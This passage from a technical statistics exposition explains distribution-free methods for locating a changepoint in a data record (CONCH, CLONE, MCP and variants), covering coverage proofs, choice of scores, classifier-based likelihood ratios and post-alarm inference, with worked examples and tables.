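which is positive for values below 1 and negative for values above 1. Moving the changepoint from 3 to 2 reassigns the third observation from the old distribution to the new one, so S₂ = −ℓ(x₃). In general, S_t is −[ℓ(x_t₊₁) + … + ℓ(x₃)] for t below 3, zero for t = 3, and ℓ(x₄) + … + ℓ(x_t) for t above 3.

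For t = 2, the observed score is −ℓ(0.2) = −1.6. The split permutations shuffle the last four values, and each lands in the third position equally often, giving scores of −1.6, 2.2, 1.8 and 2.0. One of the four is at or below −1.6, so p₂ = 0.25. For t = 1, the score depends on which two of the last five values occupy the second and third positions. Of the ten possible pairs, the observed pair, 0.3 and 0.2, gives the lowest score, so p₁ = 0.1. The calculations for the later candidates are mirror images of these.

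| Candidate t | Observed score | Equally likely sets of reassigned values | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −1.6 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −2.2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | −4.0 | 10 | 0.1 |

The 90% confidence set contains the candidates with a p-value above 0.1, which are 2, 3 and 4. The 95% set contains all five.

This result is disappointing for an analyst who knows both distributions, has the right reference estimate and can see a wide gap between the small values and the large ones. A wider gap would not change the five p-values, even if the last three values were all around a million, because the observed scores are already the lowest possible. The problem is that the record is too short. At t = 2, there is one old observation among three new ones, and under exchangeability it has a one-in-four chance of coming first.

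The same counting applies to a longer record. Suppose k new observations follow the change and a candidate lies d positions before it. The data after the candidate then contain d old values and k new ones. Even with perfect separation, the p-value from this kind of score is at least 1 divided by the number of ways to choose d positions from k + d. The table gives the smallest d at which a 95% confidence set can exclude the candidate.

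| New observations in the record | Nearest earlier candidate that the set can exclude |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19 positions before the change |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 19 | 1 |

By symmetry, the same numbers apply to candidates after the change, with old observations in place of new ones. With such a score, a record that ends ten images after a scanner was replaced can therefore never narrow the date to a single position at the 95% level. A score that also depended on the order within the true segments could sometimes produce smaller p-values, but with i.i.d. data it would do so only by chance, because that order carries no information about the change.

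Hore and Ramdas also give a randomised p-value that can shrink the confidence set for a short record. Like the monitors' p-values, it breaks ties at random, counting each shuffle with an equal score as U, a random number between 0 and 1. In the example, p₂ becomes U/4, so the 95% set excludes t = 2 with probability 20%. It excludes t = 1 with probability 50%, and the average size of the set falls from 5 to 3.55. But p₃ becomes U, so the coverage of the true changepoint for this record's values drops from 100% to exactly 95%. Two analysts with the same record can also get different sets, which would be awkward in an audit.

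### Why the set contains the true changepoint

The coverage proof concerns only the test at the true changepoint ξ, where there are m = ξ! × (n − ξ)! split permutations.

1. Shuffling within the true segments leaves the joint distribution of the record unchanged. The record therefore behaves as if someone had fixed the values on each side and then picked one of the m arrangements at random.
2. Whichever arrangement came up, its split permutations produce the same list of m arrangements, and so the same list of m scores. The p-value is the share of this list at or below the observed score.
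3. At most αm arrangements can have a p-value of α or less. Among those that do, take the one with the highest score. The others all score at or below it, and since its own p-value is at most α, no more than αm arrangements can do so.

The probability that p_ξ ≤ α is therefore at most α, so the set contains ξ with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds for every n, however small, and for any fixed collection of values on the two sides, since the proof uses only the randomness of their order.

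The proof works for any score, good or bad, provided that the analyst applies the same function to the observed record and to the shuffled ones. If the analyst had computed the reference estimate of the changepoint from the six observations and then held it fixed, the score function would have depended on the observed order. A different order would have led to a different function and different scores, and the second step of the proof would fail. The analyst can avoid this by estimating the changepoint again after every shuffle. In the six-point example, doing this with the most likely changepoint gives the same five p-values.

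### Where exchangeability and independence enter

The proof's only assumption about the data is that shuffling observations within each true segment does not change the joint distribution of the whole record. It does not use densities or require the observations within a segment to be independent.

Hore and Ramdas derive that fact by assuming that each segment is exchangeable and that the two segments are independent. Exchangeability within each segment is not enough without independence. Suppose a hospital images four patients in random order on its old scanner, then images them in the same order on its new scanner, which raises every score by exactly 1. Each segment of four is exchangeable, but each old score is paired with the new score four places later, and shuffling the segments separately usually breaks up the pairs. Of the 4! × 4! = 576 split permutations at the true changepoint,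 only 24 keep all the pairs aligned. If the analyst used a changepoint score that is lowest when the pairs are aligned, the p-value would always be 24/576, or about 0.042, so the 95% set would never contain the true changepoint.

Few analysts would choose such a score, but a guarantee for every score has to cover it. The example also shows what can go wrong in practice when the same patients or users appear on both sides of a change.

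The proof does not need full independence. Suppose the patients at one hospital tend to have dense tissue, which raises all the scores there, old and new, by the same random amount. Given that amount, the observations in each segment are i.i.d. The segments are dependent, because high old scores make high new ones more likely. But shuffling within either segment leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

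### What exchangeability adds to i.i.d. data

Any method that is valid for i.i.d. data is also valid for some data that are exchangeable but not i.i.d. Suppose a method has coverage of at least 95% for every pair of i.i.d. distributions, and a random draw chooses the pair first, as in the earlier example of the coin drawn from a bag. The overall coverage is an average of numbers that are all at least 95%, so it is at least 95% too. The method is therefore valid for all mixtures of i.i.d. pairs, which by de Finetti's theorem include every exchangeable segment that could in principle continue forever.

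Draws without replacement from a finite population are another case. Hore and Ramdas test CONCH on two urns, each holding a total of 2,500 red and blue balls, with a share of red balls of 0.5 − δ in the first and 0.5 + δ in the second. The record is 350 draws from the first urn followed by 450 from the second, all without replacement. Because each red ball drawn leaves fewer behind, the number of red balls in the first 350 draws has a variance about 14% smaller than with independent draws. A mixture of i.i.d. distributions cannot reduce this variance, so the draws do not follow such a mixture.

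The experiment used ten values of δ from 0.05 to 0.5 and averaged the width of the sets over 15 runs at each. The reported sets contained the true changepoint at every value, and they narrowed as the urns became more different. At δ = 0.5, one urn holds only blue balls and the other only red, so the colours reveal the changepoint exactly. The draws are only mildly dependent in this experiment, so an i.i.d. method might well have succeeded too, and the proof is better evidence for the guarantee than the simulation.

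Sampling without replacement departs further from independence when it exhausts the population. Suppose a clinic images each of its 60 registered patients once, in random order, before it replaces the scanner. We can treat the patients' scores as 60 fixed numbers, with only their order random. The coverage guarantee then holds without assuming that the patients were sampled from a larger population.

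### Sampling the shuffles

Six observations have few enough permutations to list, but longer records do not. For the candidate t = 400 in a record of 1,000 images, there are 400! × 600! split permutations, or about 10²²⁷⁷. Hore and Ramdas therefore draw M of them at random, independently of the data, and compute

p̂_t = (1 + number of sampled shuffles with a score ≤ the observed score) / (1 + M).

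Adding one to both the count and M includes the observed record as one more arrangement. At the true changepoint, randomly shuffling the observed record would not change its distribution. The observed record and the M shuffled ones are therefore interchangeable, so without ties the observed score is equally likely to have any rank among the M + 1 scores. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) describes an equivalent method, which adds the original order to the list of sampled ones and takes the share of the list with scores at least as extreme as the observed score.

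Leaving out the correction makes the p-values too small. Suppose an analyst samples ten shuffles and computes the uncorrected share. At the true changepoint, the observed score is the lowest of the eleven with probability 1/11, and the p-value is then zero. A nominal 95% confidence set would therefore omit the true changepoint about 9% of the time. With the correction, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, so ten shuffles cannot exclude any candidate changepoint at the 95% level. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that most published permutation p-values are too small by about one divided by the number of permutations, and that many software packages can return exactly zero.

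With 300 shuffles, the number Hore and Ramdas use in most of their experiments, the correction lowers the chance of omitting the true changepoint at the 95% level only from 16/301 (5.3%) to 15/301 (5.0%). For a record of 1,000 observations, the full calculation takes 999 × 300, or about 300,000, evaluations of the score. This is quick if the score is a sum of stored numbers but slow if every shuffle requires retraining a model.

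Because the shuffles are sampled at random, borderline candidates can enter or leave the set from one run to the next. A p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points with 300 shuffles and 0.2 points with 10,000. The coverage guarantee allows for this noise, but the analyst should fix the number of shuffles and the random seed beforehand, since repeating the calculation until the set looks right would void the guarantee.

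Because each candidate is tested separately, the confidence set can have gaps. In one simulation in *Changepoint localization via nested exchangeability tests* (Hore and Ramdas, 2026), the true changepoint was 400 and the set consisted of 397, 398 and 400. An operator who wants an unbroken period can use the interval from the smallest to the largest candidate in the set. Adding candidates cannot remove the true one, so this interval has the same coverage guarantee, as Hore and Ramdas point out.

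### Every distribution-free set is a CONCH set

Hore and Ramdas prove that CONCH includes all distribution-free approaches. For any rule C that produces distribution-free confidence sets at level 1 − α, in the sense defined earlier, there is a plausibility score for which CONCH returns exactly the same set as C for every record.

The score S_t is 1 if C contains t and 0 otherwise. When C contains t, no shuffle can exceed the observed score of 1, so p_t = 1 and CONCH keeps t. When C omits t, the observed score is 0, and p_t is the share of split permutations after which C would still omit t. The remaining step is to show that this share is at most α.

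Randomly shuffling the observed values within each side of t produces a new record whose changepoint is t by construction. The values within each side are exchangeable, and the two sides are independent of each other. The coverage guarantee of C therefore applies to the new record, so C omits t after at most a fraction α of the shuffles. CONCH therefore drops t as well.

The theorem implies that no distribution-free method can do better than CONCH with the best score, so an analyst who wants a narrower confidence set without stronger assumptions need only look for a better score. But the theorem doesn't show how to find one, because the score in its proof can be constructed only if the set it reproduces is already known. The theorem also applies only to methods that always return the same set for the same record, which excludes those that break ties at random.

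The requirement of coverage for all exchangeable segments is essential to the theorem, because a method that relies on the i.i.d. assumption can fall outside it. One contrived example is a rule that starts with a 96% CONCH set and deletes every candidate from 7 onwards whenever the first seven observations are the numbers 1 to 7 in some order. If the segments are i.i.d. and the true changepoint is 7 or later, this pattern has a probability of at most 0.6%, as calculated earlier, so coverage stays above 95%. But if the old segment consists of seven numbered balls drawn from an urn until it is empty, the pattern always appears and the rule always deletes the true changepoint. So although the rule is valid at the 95% level for i.i.d. data, no score turns it into a 95% CONCH set.

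The 0-or-1 score can also correct a set that has no coverage guarantee, such as one from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. If the bootstrap set omits t, CONCH adds t whenever the same bootstrap procedure also omits it on more than a fraction α of the shuffles. The corrected set has valid coverage but may be much wider than the original.

### Records in which nothing changed

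When a record contains no change, each candidate stays in the confidence set with probability at least 1 − α, because the coverage proof does not require the two segments to differ. The expected size of the set is therefore at least (1 − α)(n − 1). For a record of 1,000 images, a 95% set contains at least 949 of the 999 candidates on average.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Offline changepoint localization using a matrix of conformal p-values*, observed this with MCP, an earlier distribution-free method that also tests every candidate. They simulated records of 500 normally distributed observations with no change. The 95% confidence sets contained 476.0 positions on average and the 50% sets contained 250.4, close to the predicted 475 and 250.

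When a record contains no change, the set keeps near 95% of the candidates on average, but some sets can be much narrower. Neighbouring candidates divide the record in almost the same way, so the method tends to keep or drop them together and can exclude a long stretch. The expected share of excluded candidates is at most 5%, so by Markov's inequality the chance of excluding at least half of them is at most 0.05/0.5 = 10%, and the chance of excluding at least nine tenths is at most 5.6%. A 95% set that covers less than a tenth of the record is therefore some evidence of a change, although the method was not designed to test for one.

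A dedicated test is usually better for deciding whether a change occurred. Hore and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free inference on the number of changepoints*, test the hypothesis of no change by shuffling the entire record instead of each side separately. The p-value is again the share of shuffles with a score no larger than the observed one, but the score now measures how plausible it is that nothing changed. In the six-point example, a suitable score is the average of the first three values minus the average of the last three. There are 20 ways to divide six values into a first and a last three, and the observed division gives the lowest score, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. Six observations are therefore just enough to conclude at the 5% level that a change occurred, even though the 95% confidence set still includes every possible date.

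If a team reports a confidence set only when a test of no change rejects, the error rate among the reported sets can be higher than the nominal rate. Suppose 100 records each contain a change. If the team computed a 95% confidence set for every record, about five at most would miss the true changepoint. But if the test rejects for only 50 of the records, all five misses could be among those 50, and up to 10% of the reported sets would be wrong. Dandapanthula and Ramdas avoid this by treating "no change" as one more candidate, labeled n. Every record then has exactly one true candidate, whether or not a change occurred, and the set contains it with probability at least 1 − α. If the set includes n, the record may not contain a change.

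A confidence set that includes n does not prove that the record is stable, although one that excludes n is evidence of a change. Hore and Ramdas show that no distribution-free method can give a useful upper limit on how many changes a record contains. For any record, a valid upper confidence bound at level 1 − α must equal n − 1, the largest possible number of changes, with probability at least 1 − α. This is because each observation could have come from its own distribution, one that almost always produces exactly that value, so a record with a change after every observation could look the same as a stable one.

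## Choosing the score and method that give a narrow confidence set

CONCH's coverage guarantee holds for any plausibility score, but a poor score makes the confidence set too wide to be useful. If shuffling the data within each side of a candidate changepoint never changes the score, the confidence set includes every candidate.

An analyst can easily choose, by accident, a score that doesn't change when the observations within each side of t are shuffled. One example is the likelihood of a change at t, which is the product of the old density at every observation up to t and the new density at every later one. Shuffling within the sides only reorders the factors. Dividing this likelihood by the likelihood of a change somewhere else, such as at the best estimate of the changepoint, makes it useful. The two likelihoods differ only in which density applies to the observations between the two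 positions, and shuffling changes which observations those are.

A score can also be too coarse. Hore and Ramdas prove that a strictly increasing transformation, such as taking the logarithm, leaves the confidence set unchanged, while one that gives different scores the same value can widen it but never narrow it. In the earlier record of six observations, the equally likely scores for candidate 2 were −1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, and the observed score was the lowest, so the p-value was 0.25. Rounding the scores to the nearest ten would make them all equal and raise the p-value to 1.

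### Why the likelihood ratio is the best score

The classical Neyman–Pearson lemma concerns tests of one fully specified hypothesis against another. Among tests with the same risk of rejecting the hypothesis when it is true, the one that rejects it for data with the highest ratio of the alternative's likelihood to the hypothesis's has the best chance of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Dandapanthula and Ramdas proved a conformal version for p-values that rank single observations, and Hore and Ramdas proved one for split permutations.

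The six-observation record illustrates the version for split permutations. Its old scores are normal with mean 0, its new scores are normal with mean 2, and the change comes after the third observation. The values to the right of candidate 2 are 0.2, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0. If the change had come right after the second observation, each of these values would have a 25% probability of coming first. If it came after the third, the first value is old and the others are new, and 0.2 comes first with probability 92%. A test that can reject in only one of these four cases should therefore reject when 0.2 comes first, which is the case with the highest likelihood ratio.

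For i.i.d. data on each side of the change, the best score for candidate t is

S_t = (likelihood of a change at t) / (likelihood of a change at ξ).

No other score gives the randomised version of CONCH a confidence set with a smaller expected size. But the formula contains the true changepoint ξ, which the analyst is trying to find. Hore and Ramdas replace ξ with the position that has the highest likelihood, which they recompute after every shuffle. If the densities are also unknown, the analyst can estimate them from the observations on each side by fitting either a family such as the normal distribution or a smooth curve (a kernel density estimate).

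A simpler score is the size of the difference between the weighted averages on the two sides of t. Observation i has weight 1 − |i − t|/n, so the observations nearest t count most. If t is wrong, the observations just before and just after it come from the same distribution, which tends to make the difference smaller. With equal weights, shuffling would not change the score, so it would be useless. The weighted score works well for a change in the average but poorly for a change in the spread alone.

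### Approximating the ratio with a classifier

Estimating the density of images or text is very hard, but estimating a ratio of two densities is a classification problem. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier outputs the probability g(x) that input x is new. By Bayes' rule,

log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) = log(g(x)/(1 − g(x))) − log(π₁/π₀),

where f₀ and f₁ are the old and new densities, and π₀ and π₁ are the shares of old and new inputs in the training data. The first term on the right is the classifier's log-odds. With equal numbers of old and new training inputs the second term is zero, so an output of 0.9 means a log ratio of log 9, or about 2.2. If three quarters of the training inputs were new, the same output would mean log 9 − log 3, or about 1.1.

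Some calibration errors don't widen the confidence set. For example, if a classifier trained on balanced data is overconfident, with all its log-odds twice as large as they should be, every plausibility score doubles and the set stays the same. The set widens when the classifier confuses old inputs with new ones.

The classifier must be trained on examples from outside the record. If it were trained on the record's own images, labelled by date, it could memorise which images came early. Its scores would then depend on the original order in a way that shuffling does not reproduce.

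### Learning the score from the record itself

Without outside examples, the analyst must learn the ratio from the record. Refitting the model after every shuffle preserves the coverage guarantee but is usually too slow. CONCH-SPLIT, a variant by Hore and Ramdas, needs only one fit. The analyst typically learns the score from the odd-numbered inputs, freezes it, and computes the p-values from the even-numbered ones, so that both halves span the whole period. The guarantee holds because, given the training half, the other inputs on each side of the change are still exchangeable.

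Splitting leaves less data for both tasks and makes the dates coarser, because each position among the even-numbered inputs corresponds to two positions in the full record. If CONCH keeps positions 198 to 201 of the 500 even-numbered inputs, the set for the full record contains positions 396 to 403. It also contains position 1, because a change right after the first input would leave no old inputs in the even-numbered half.

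The split can be uneven. Hore and Ramdas varied the share of the record used for the p-values from 10% to 90%, in simulated records of 1,000 observations with a change after the 400th. At 10%, each position that CONCH kept represented about ten in the full record, so the sets were wide. At 90%, too little data remained to learn a good score, which also widened the sets, though generally by less. Intermediate shares worked best. An analyst can also use every input for both purposes by running the method twice at the 97.5% level, swapping the roles of the two parts for the second run, and keeping only the candidates in both sets. The resulting set has 95% coverage.

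### Widths on simulated data, images and text

Hore and Ramdas tested CONCH on several kinds of records. They trained or obtained every classifier separately from the record.

| Change | Length | Changepoint | Score | Confidence set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal data, mean −1 to mean 1 | 1,000 | 400 | Weighted means | [385, 408] |
| The same | 1,000 | 400 | Likelihood ratio | {397, 398, 400} |
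| Photographs to sketches | 800 | 350 | Image classifier | [350, 351] |
| Handwritten 1s to 7s | 1,000 | 400 | Image classifier | {400} |
| Bears to beavers | 1,000 | 400 | Classifier after 5 rounds of training | [387, 434] |
| The same | 1,000 | 400 | Classifier after 25 rounds | [398, 405] and 408, 415, 419 |
| Film reviews, all positive to all negative | 1,000 | 400 | Sentiment classifier | [400, 401] |
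| Film reviews, 60% positive to 40% positive | 1,000 | 400 | Sentiment classifier | [326, 463] |

The normal data had a standard deviation of 1. In this example, the likelihood ratio gave the same set of 3 positions whether the analyst knew both densities, fitted normal distributions or used kernel density estimates. Using weighted means instead widened the set to 24 positions.

The photographs and sketches came from DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. Hore and Ramdas removed the colour to make the task harder and trained the classifier on 2,000 other images. The reviews came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and the classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model that others had fine-tuned to recognise sentiment.

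The confidence set in the last row of the table would be wide even with a perfect sentiment classifier. When the share of positive reviews falls from 60% to 40%, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows by an average of 0.08 per review, so it takes about 37 reviews to reach a ratio of 20 to 1. With the normal data, it grows by an average of 2 per observation, so two observations are usually enough.

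Each row describes a single record, and the width would vary between records. Hore and Ramdas checked coverage separately on 500 simulated records for each of four scores and three sizes of shift. The observed coverage was close to the 90% target or somewhat higher.

An operator who needs a single date can take the candidate with the highest p-value. Hore and Ramdas tested this estimate in simulations with 500 observations and a change after the 200th. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the estimate based on normal densities fitted to the data fell within 25 positions of the true changepoint in 83% of runs. The best of five other nonparametric estimators did so in 25%. The comparison favours CONCH because CONCH used the fact that the data were normal and the other estimators did not.

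### MCP: testing the ranks on each side

MCP, short for matrix of conformal p-values, is the earlier method by Dandapanthula and Ramdas. It looks for any unusual pattern in the ranks on either side of a candidate t:

1. Starting from the first observation, it ranks each one up to t among those seen so far, as a conformal monitor does, and turns each rank into a p-value.
2. It does the same for the observations after t, working backwards from the end of the record.
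3. It places these n p-values in column t of a matrix. If t is the true changepoint, the p-values on each side are independent and uniform.
4. For each side, it measures the largest gap between the share of p-values at or below any level and that level. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. It multiplies the distance by the square root of the number of p-values on that side and converts the result into a single p-value.
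5. It combines the p-values for the two sides, for example by doubling the smaller one, and keeps t if the result exceeds α.

The scoring rule may differ for each candidate changepoint t. When ranking observations on one side of t, it can use all the observations on the other side, including their order, because t separates the two sides if it is the true changepoint. The basic algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to n².

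Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested MCP with pre-trained classifiers on changes from bears to beavers, changes of sentiment in text, and accelerometer recordings of human activity. They report narrow confidence sets even for changes that are hard to detect.

Hore and Ramdas compared MCP with CONCH on the simulated normal data. MCP used the true likelihood ratio as its score, and its confidence set was [362, 432], about three times as wide as the set CONCH produced using weighted means.

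Most of this width comes from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Suppose the old and new scores don't overlap at all, and consider candidate 430. The observations to its left are 400 old ones followed by 30 new ones, and the new ones all have p-values near zero. The distance from uniform is about 0.065, and multiplying by the square root of 430 gives 1.35. A test at the 2.5% level, which allows for doubling, rejects only above about 1.48, so MCP keeps the candidate. By this rough calculation, which ignores chance variation, the 95% set runs from about 361 to 433 even with perfect separation. The test ignores the order of the p-values, so it cannot take into account that the unusual ones are all next to the candidate, whereas CONCH with a likelihood ratio uses exactly those observations.

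Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values*, gave the first guarantees on the size of MCP's sets. Before that, no result ruled out sets that would often contain nearly the whole record. They also constructed a point estimate of the changepoint and showed that it is consistent, meaning the ratio of the estimate to the true changepoint approaches 1 as the record grows. For analysts who don't know the densities, they proposed a score that can be computed from data and has power approaching that of the true likelihood ratio.

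This theory depends on how far the p-values depart from uniform after a change, and the paper's exact formula for that departure needs a correction. In the formula, given the observed values but not their order, the probability that the newest observation has a particular value is proportional to that value's density ratio, f₁/f₀, wherever the change lies. This is right when only the newest observation comes from the new distribution, but can be wrong when earlier observations do too. Suppose three values have density ratios of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. If only the newest observation comes from the new distribution, it has the third value with probability 3/4. If the last two observations do, that probability falls to 6/13, because the other one could have the third value instead.

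Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use the formula to show that the p-values stay away from uniform in long records if the change comes at a fixed fraction of the record. That conclusion still holds for continuous scores, because in a long record the rank of a score from after the change is uniform only if the new distribution equals the mixture of old and new, which requires the old and new distributions to be the same.

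### CLONE: an interval around an existing estimate

Hore and Ramdas introduced CLONE (changepoint localization via nested exchangeability testing) in November 2026. It starts from a changepoint estimate, which can come from any method, and tests whether the data around that estimate are exchangeable.

The analyst computes the estimate from the odd-numbered inputs and runs the tests on the even-numbered ones. The first interval contains every candidate. CLONE then halves the radius around the estimate and shuffles all the data in the smaller window to test whether they are exchangeable. If the test rejects, the change probably lies inside the window, so CLONE halves the radius again. At the first window where the test does not reject, CLONE stops and returns the previous interval. If every test rejects, it returns only the estimate. Each position in the even-numbered half again corresponds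 to two positions in the full record.

Suppose a record of 1,000 images changes after image 400, which is the 200th even-numbered image. A classifier gives all old images one score and all new images another, but a cruder method supplies the estimate and places the change after the 203rd even-numbered image. CLONE's score is the average before the estimate minus the average after it, within the window. With a radius of 9, the window holds 7 old images and 13 new ones, and all the old ones are in its first half. A random shuffle puts them all there only 0.15% of the time, so the test rejects. With a radius of 4, the window holds 2 old images and 8 new ones, and a shuffle puts both old ones in the first half 22% of the time, so the test does not reject. CLONE therefore returns the interval with a radius of 9, which runs from image 388 to image 425 in the full record.

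The interval misses the true changepoint only if CLONE wrongly rejects at the first window too small to reach it. The estimate fixes in advance which window that is. All the data in that window come from the same side of the change, so the test rejects with probability at most α. The other tests cannot cause a miss on their own, so CLONE needs no correction for multiple testing. The proof assumes that the change does not come right after the first observation or right before the last.

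For a record of 1,000 inputs, CLONE needs at most 9 permutation tests on the even-numbered half, while CONCH-SPLIT needs 499. For a million inputs, CLONE needs at most 19 and CONCH-SPLIT needs 499,999. CLONE also returns an unbroken interval every time.

The drawback of CLONE is its wider interval. In the example above, CONCH-SPLIT with the same estimate and classifier would keep only positions 1 and 400 to 407. Its tests use all the images on one side of a candidate, while the window that stopped CLONE held only ten. In simulations with 500 normally distributed observations, Hore and Ramdas also found that the interval from CONCH's smallest to its largest candidate was narrower than CLONE's, but CLONE took much less time.

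The tests of CLONE used the 90% level and 1,000 shuffles per window. On the normal data, its average coverage was at least 90% for every size of shift. On ten records of 800 images that changed from photographs to sketches, the intervals were narrow compared with the record. On film reviews, the intervals were narrow for a large change in sentiment but wide for a small one. They also tended to be wide when the initial estimate was far from the truth.

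### How the width changes in longer records

Suppose the record grows while the change stays at the same fraction of it, say 40% of the way through. If the analyst knows the true likelihood ratio, the number of candidates in the CONCH-SPLIT set stays bounded, so a record ten times as long gives a set of about the same width. If the analyst instead learns the ratio, and the estimate's mean squared error shrinks to zero, the set's share of the record also shrinks to zero, but the number of candidates can still grow more slowly than the record. The MCP set probably grows this way. By the rough calculation above, it would be about three times as wide for a record ten times as long.

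The CLONE paper gives a more precise result, which covers both CLONE and the interval from CONCH-SPLIT's smallest candidate to its largest. It uses a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = (average old score − average new score) / √(variance of old scores + variance of new scores).

The score here is an estimate of log(f₀/f₁), learned from separate data. The width is at most on the order of 1/SNR² or a constant, whichever is larger. For example, if the average scores differ by 0.2 and both variances are 1, then 1/SNR² is 50. Halving the difference raises it to 200. The theorem holds if the average score is clearly positive for old inputs, clearly negative for new ones, and varies little with the training data, even if the estimate doesn't approach the true ratio. An imperfect classifier can therefore keep the width bounded when the change is fixed.

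Both methods give wider sets as the change becomes harder to detect. With the true likelihood ratio, the width grows at a rate that Hore and Ramdas prove no valid confidence set can improve on, even if its designer knows both distributions. A better method could still give sets that are narrower by a constant factor, and the difference between 8 positions and 38 matters to an operator.

### Calibrating a bootstrap or Bayesian set

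Some teams already have a changepoint method that returns a confidence set without a distribution-free guarantee. An earlier example corrected such a set by giving each candidate t a score of 1 if the set contained it and 0 otherwise. A finer score is 1/(1 + distance from t to the nearest member of the original set), which can only narrow the corrected set. But both scores are still coarse, and for candidates near the ends of the record they may hardly change under shuffling, which keeps those candidates in the corrected set.

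CONCH-CAL, also by Hore and Ramdas, uses more of the original method's output. If the method gives each candidate a p-value and also returns a best estimate t₀, the score is

S_t = (original p-value at t) / (original p-value at t₀).

After every shuffle, the analyst reruns the original method, including its choice of t₀, and then computes the CONCH p-values as usual. Dividing by the value at t₀ isn't necessary for coverage, but the sets were much wider without it. A Bayesian analyst could use posterior probabilities in place of the p-values. If every date has the same prior probability, the score is a ratio of likelihoods averaged over the unknown parameters, which is close to the best form.

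Hore and Ramdas tried CONCH-CAL on a bootstrap method designed for normal data, using records of 500 observations with a change after the 200th. On normal data, it narrowed the bootstrap interval from [180, 224] to [197, 205]. On data from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, it narrowed the interval from [140, 258] to [196, 202]. Each result comes from a single record, and the narrower interval on the noisier data is probably luck. With 300 shuffles for each of 499 candidates, the analyst must also run the whole bootstrap about 150,000 times.

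An analyst with only a point estimate can still use CONCH. The score compares the likelihood of a change at t with that of a change at the estimate, and CONCH reruns the estimator after every shuffle. CLONE also builds a confidence set from a point estimate, but it runs the estimator only once.

### Reporting a date only after detecting a change

Reporting a confidence set only when a test finds a change can raise the error rate among the reported sets. The CLONE paper gives two ways to keep that rate at or below α.

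With CLONE, the team can run the detection test on the training half, the odd-numbered inputs it already uses for the estimate. The coverage guarantee holds for any fixed training half, so it also holds among the records where the test detects a change in that half.

With CONCH, the team can use the whole record both to detect a change and to date it, if it computes the p-value differently. For each candidate date, it keeps only the shuffles on which the detection test would also have found a change, because it would not have reported the others. The p-value is the share of the remaining shuffles with a score no higher than the observed one. The team must run the detection test on every shuffle to do this.

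### Choosing a method

CONCH with a classifier's log-odds is the best default when the team has separate examples of old and new inputs. Once the classifier has scored every input, each shuffle only rearranges stored numbers. CLONE is better for very long records or when a report needs an unbroken interval.

| Data and tools available | Method | Computing cost | Unbroken interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
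| Images or text, with a classifier trained on separate examples | CONCH with log-odds | n − 1 tests, each shuffle cheap | Only after filling any gaps |
| Numerical data from a known family, such as the normal | CONCH with a fitted likelihood ratio | n − 1 tests, with refitting after every shuffle | Only after filling any gaps |
| Numerical data with a shift in the average | CONCH with weighted means | n − 1 tests, each shuffle cheap | Only after filling any gaps |
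| Images or text, with no classifier or outside examples | CONCH-SPLIT | One model fit, then about n/2 tests | Only after filling any gaps and ruling out position 1 |
| A very long record, or a trusted estimate of the date | CLONE | One estimate, then about log₂ n tests | Always |
| An existing bootstrap or Bayesian method | CONCH-CAL | Very high, because the method runs again after every shuffle | Only after filling any gaps |
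| Doubt about whether anything changed | MCP with "no change" as a candidate, or CONCH or CLONE after a detection test | About n² steps for MCP; one extra test for CLONE; a test on every shuffle for CONCH | Always with CLONE, if it reports a set |

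## Locating the change after a live alarm

CONCH and CLONE need a record of fixed length, but a live monitor ends the record when it raises an alarm. As before, T is the index of the first new observation and τ is the position of the alarm.

### How an alarm affects the order of the data

Suppose a monitor stops at the first score above 0.95. All earlier scores were 0.95 or lower, so the last score is always the largest, even if nothing has changed. In an exchangeable record of 30 scores without ties, the last would be the largest with probability only 1/30.

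This can make the CONCH set of Hore and Ramdas omit the true changepoint every time. Suppose the new distribution favours high scores. The plausibility score for each candidate is the likelihood of a change there divided by the likelihood of a change just before the last observation. At the true changepoint, this ratio is lowest when the largest new score comes last, and the stopping rule guarantees that it does. If there are 20 new observations, a shuffle puts the largest score last with probability 1/20, so the p-value is 0.05 and the 95% set omits the true changepoint. With more new observations, the p-value is even smaller.

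Comparing only records of the same length does not help, because the largest score comes last in all of them. The old data can also lose their exchangeability. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm after two high scores in a row, and two of the first three scores are high. If the monitor reaches the fourth input, the order must have been high, low, high, because two adjacent high scores would have triggered the alarm by the third. CUSUM has both problems in a milder form, because runs of unusual scores trigger its alarm.

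### Analysing a fixed record only after an alarm

The operator can avoid the problem by fixing the length of the record in advance. For example, a hospital could run its monitor for a whole month and compute a CONCH set from all of that month's images only if there was an alarm. The only remaining problem is that the hospital analyses just the months with an alarm.

A miss means that the set omits the true changepoint. Its probability given an alarm is

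P(miss | alarm) = P(miss and alarm) / P(alarm) ≤ P(miss) / P(alarm) ≤ α / P(alarm).

This generalizes the earlier example in which a test rejected for only half of the records. With α = 0.05, the limit is 5.6% if the chance of an alarm is 90%, but 50% for a subtle change where that chance is 10%.

The hospital can't compensate by lowering α, because the probability of an alarm depends on the size of the change, which it doesn't know. It could use the CONCH correction described earlier, which keeps only the shuffles that would also have caused an alarm, but it would still have to wait until the end of the month. Methods for live alarms instead divide by the probability of no alarm before the change. That probability depends only on the old data, so an operator can often calculate or simulate it.

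### Why the guarantee assumes a true alarm

A bounded average run length rules out unconditional coverage, as Saha and Ramdas (2025) prove in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*. Their proof uses the fact that a set computed at the alarm time τ can list only positions up to τ, so it can contain the changepoint T only if the alarm comes at or after the change.

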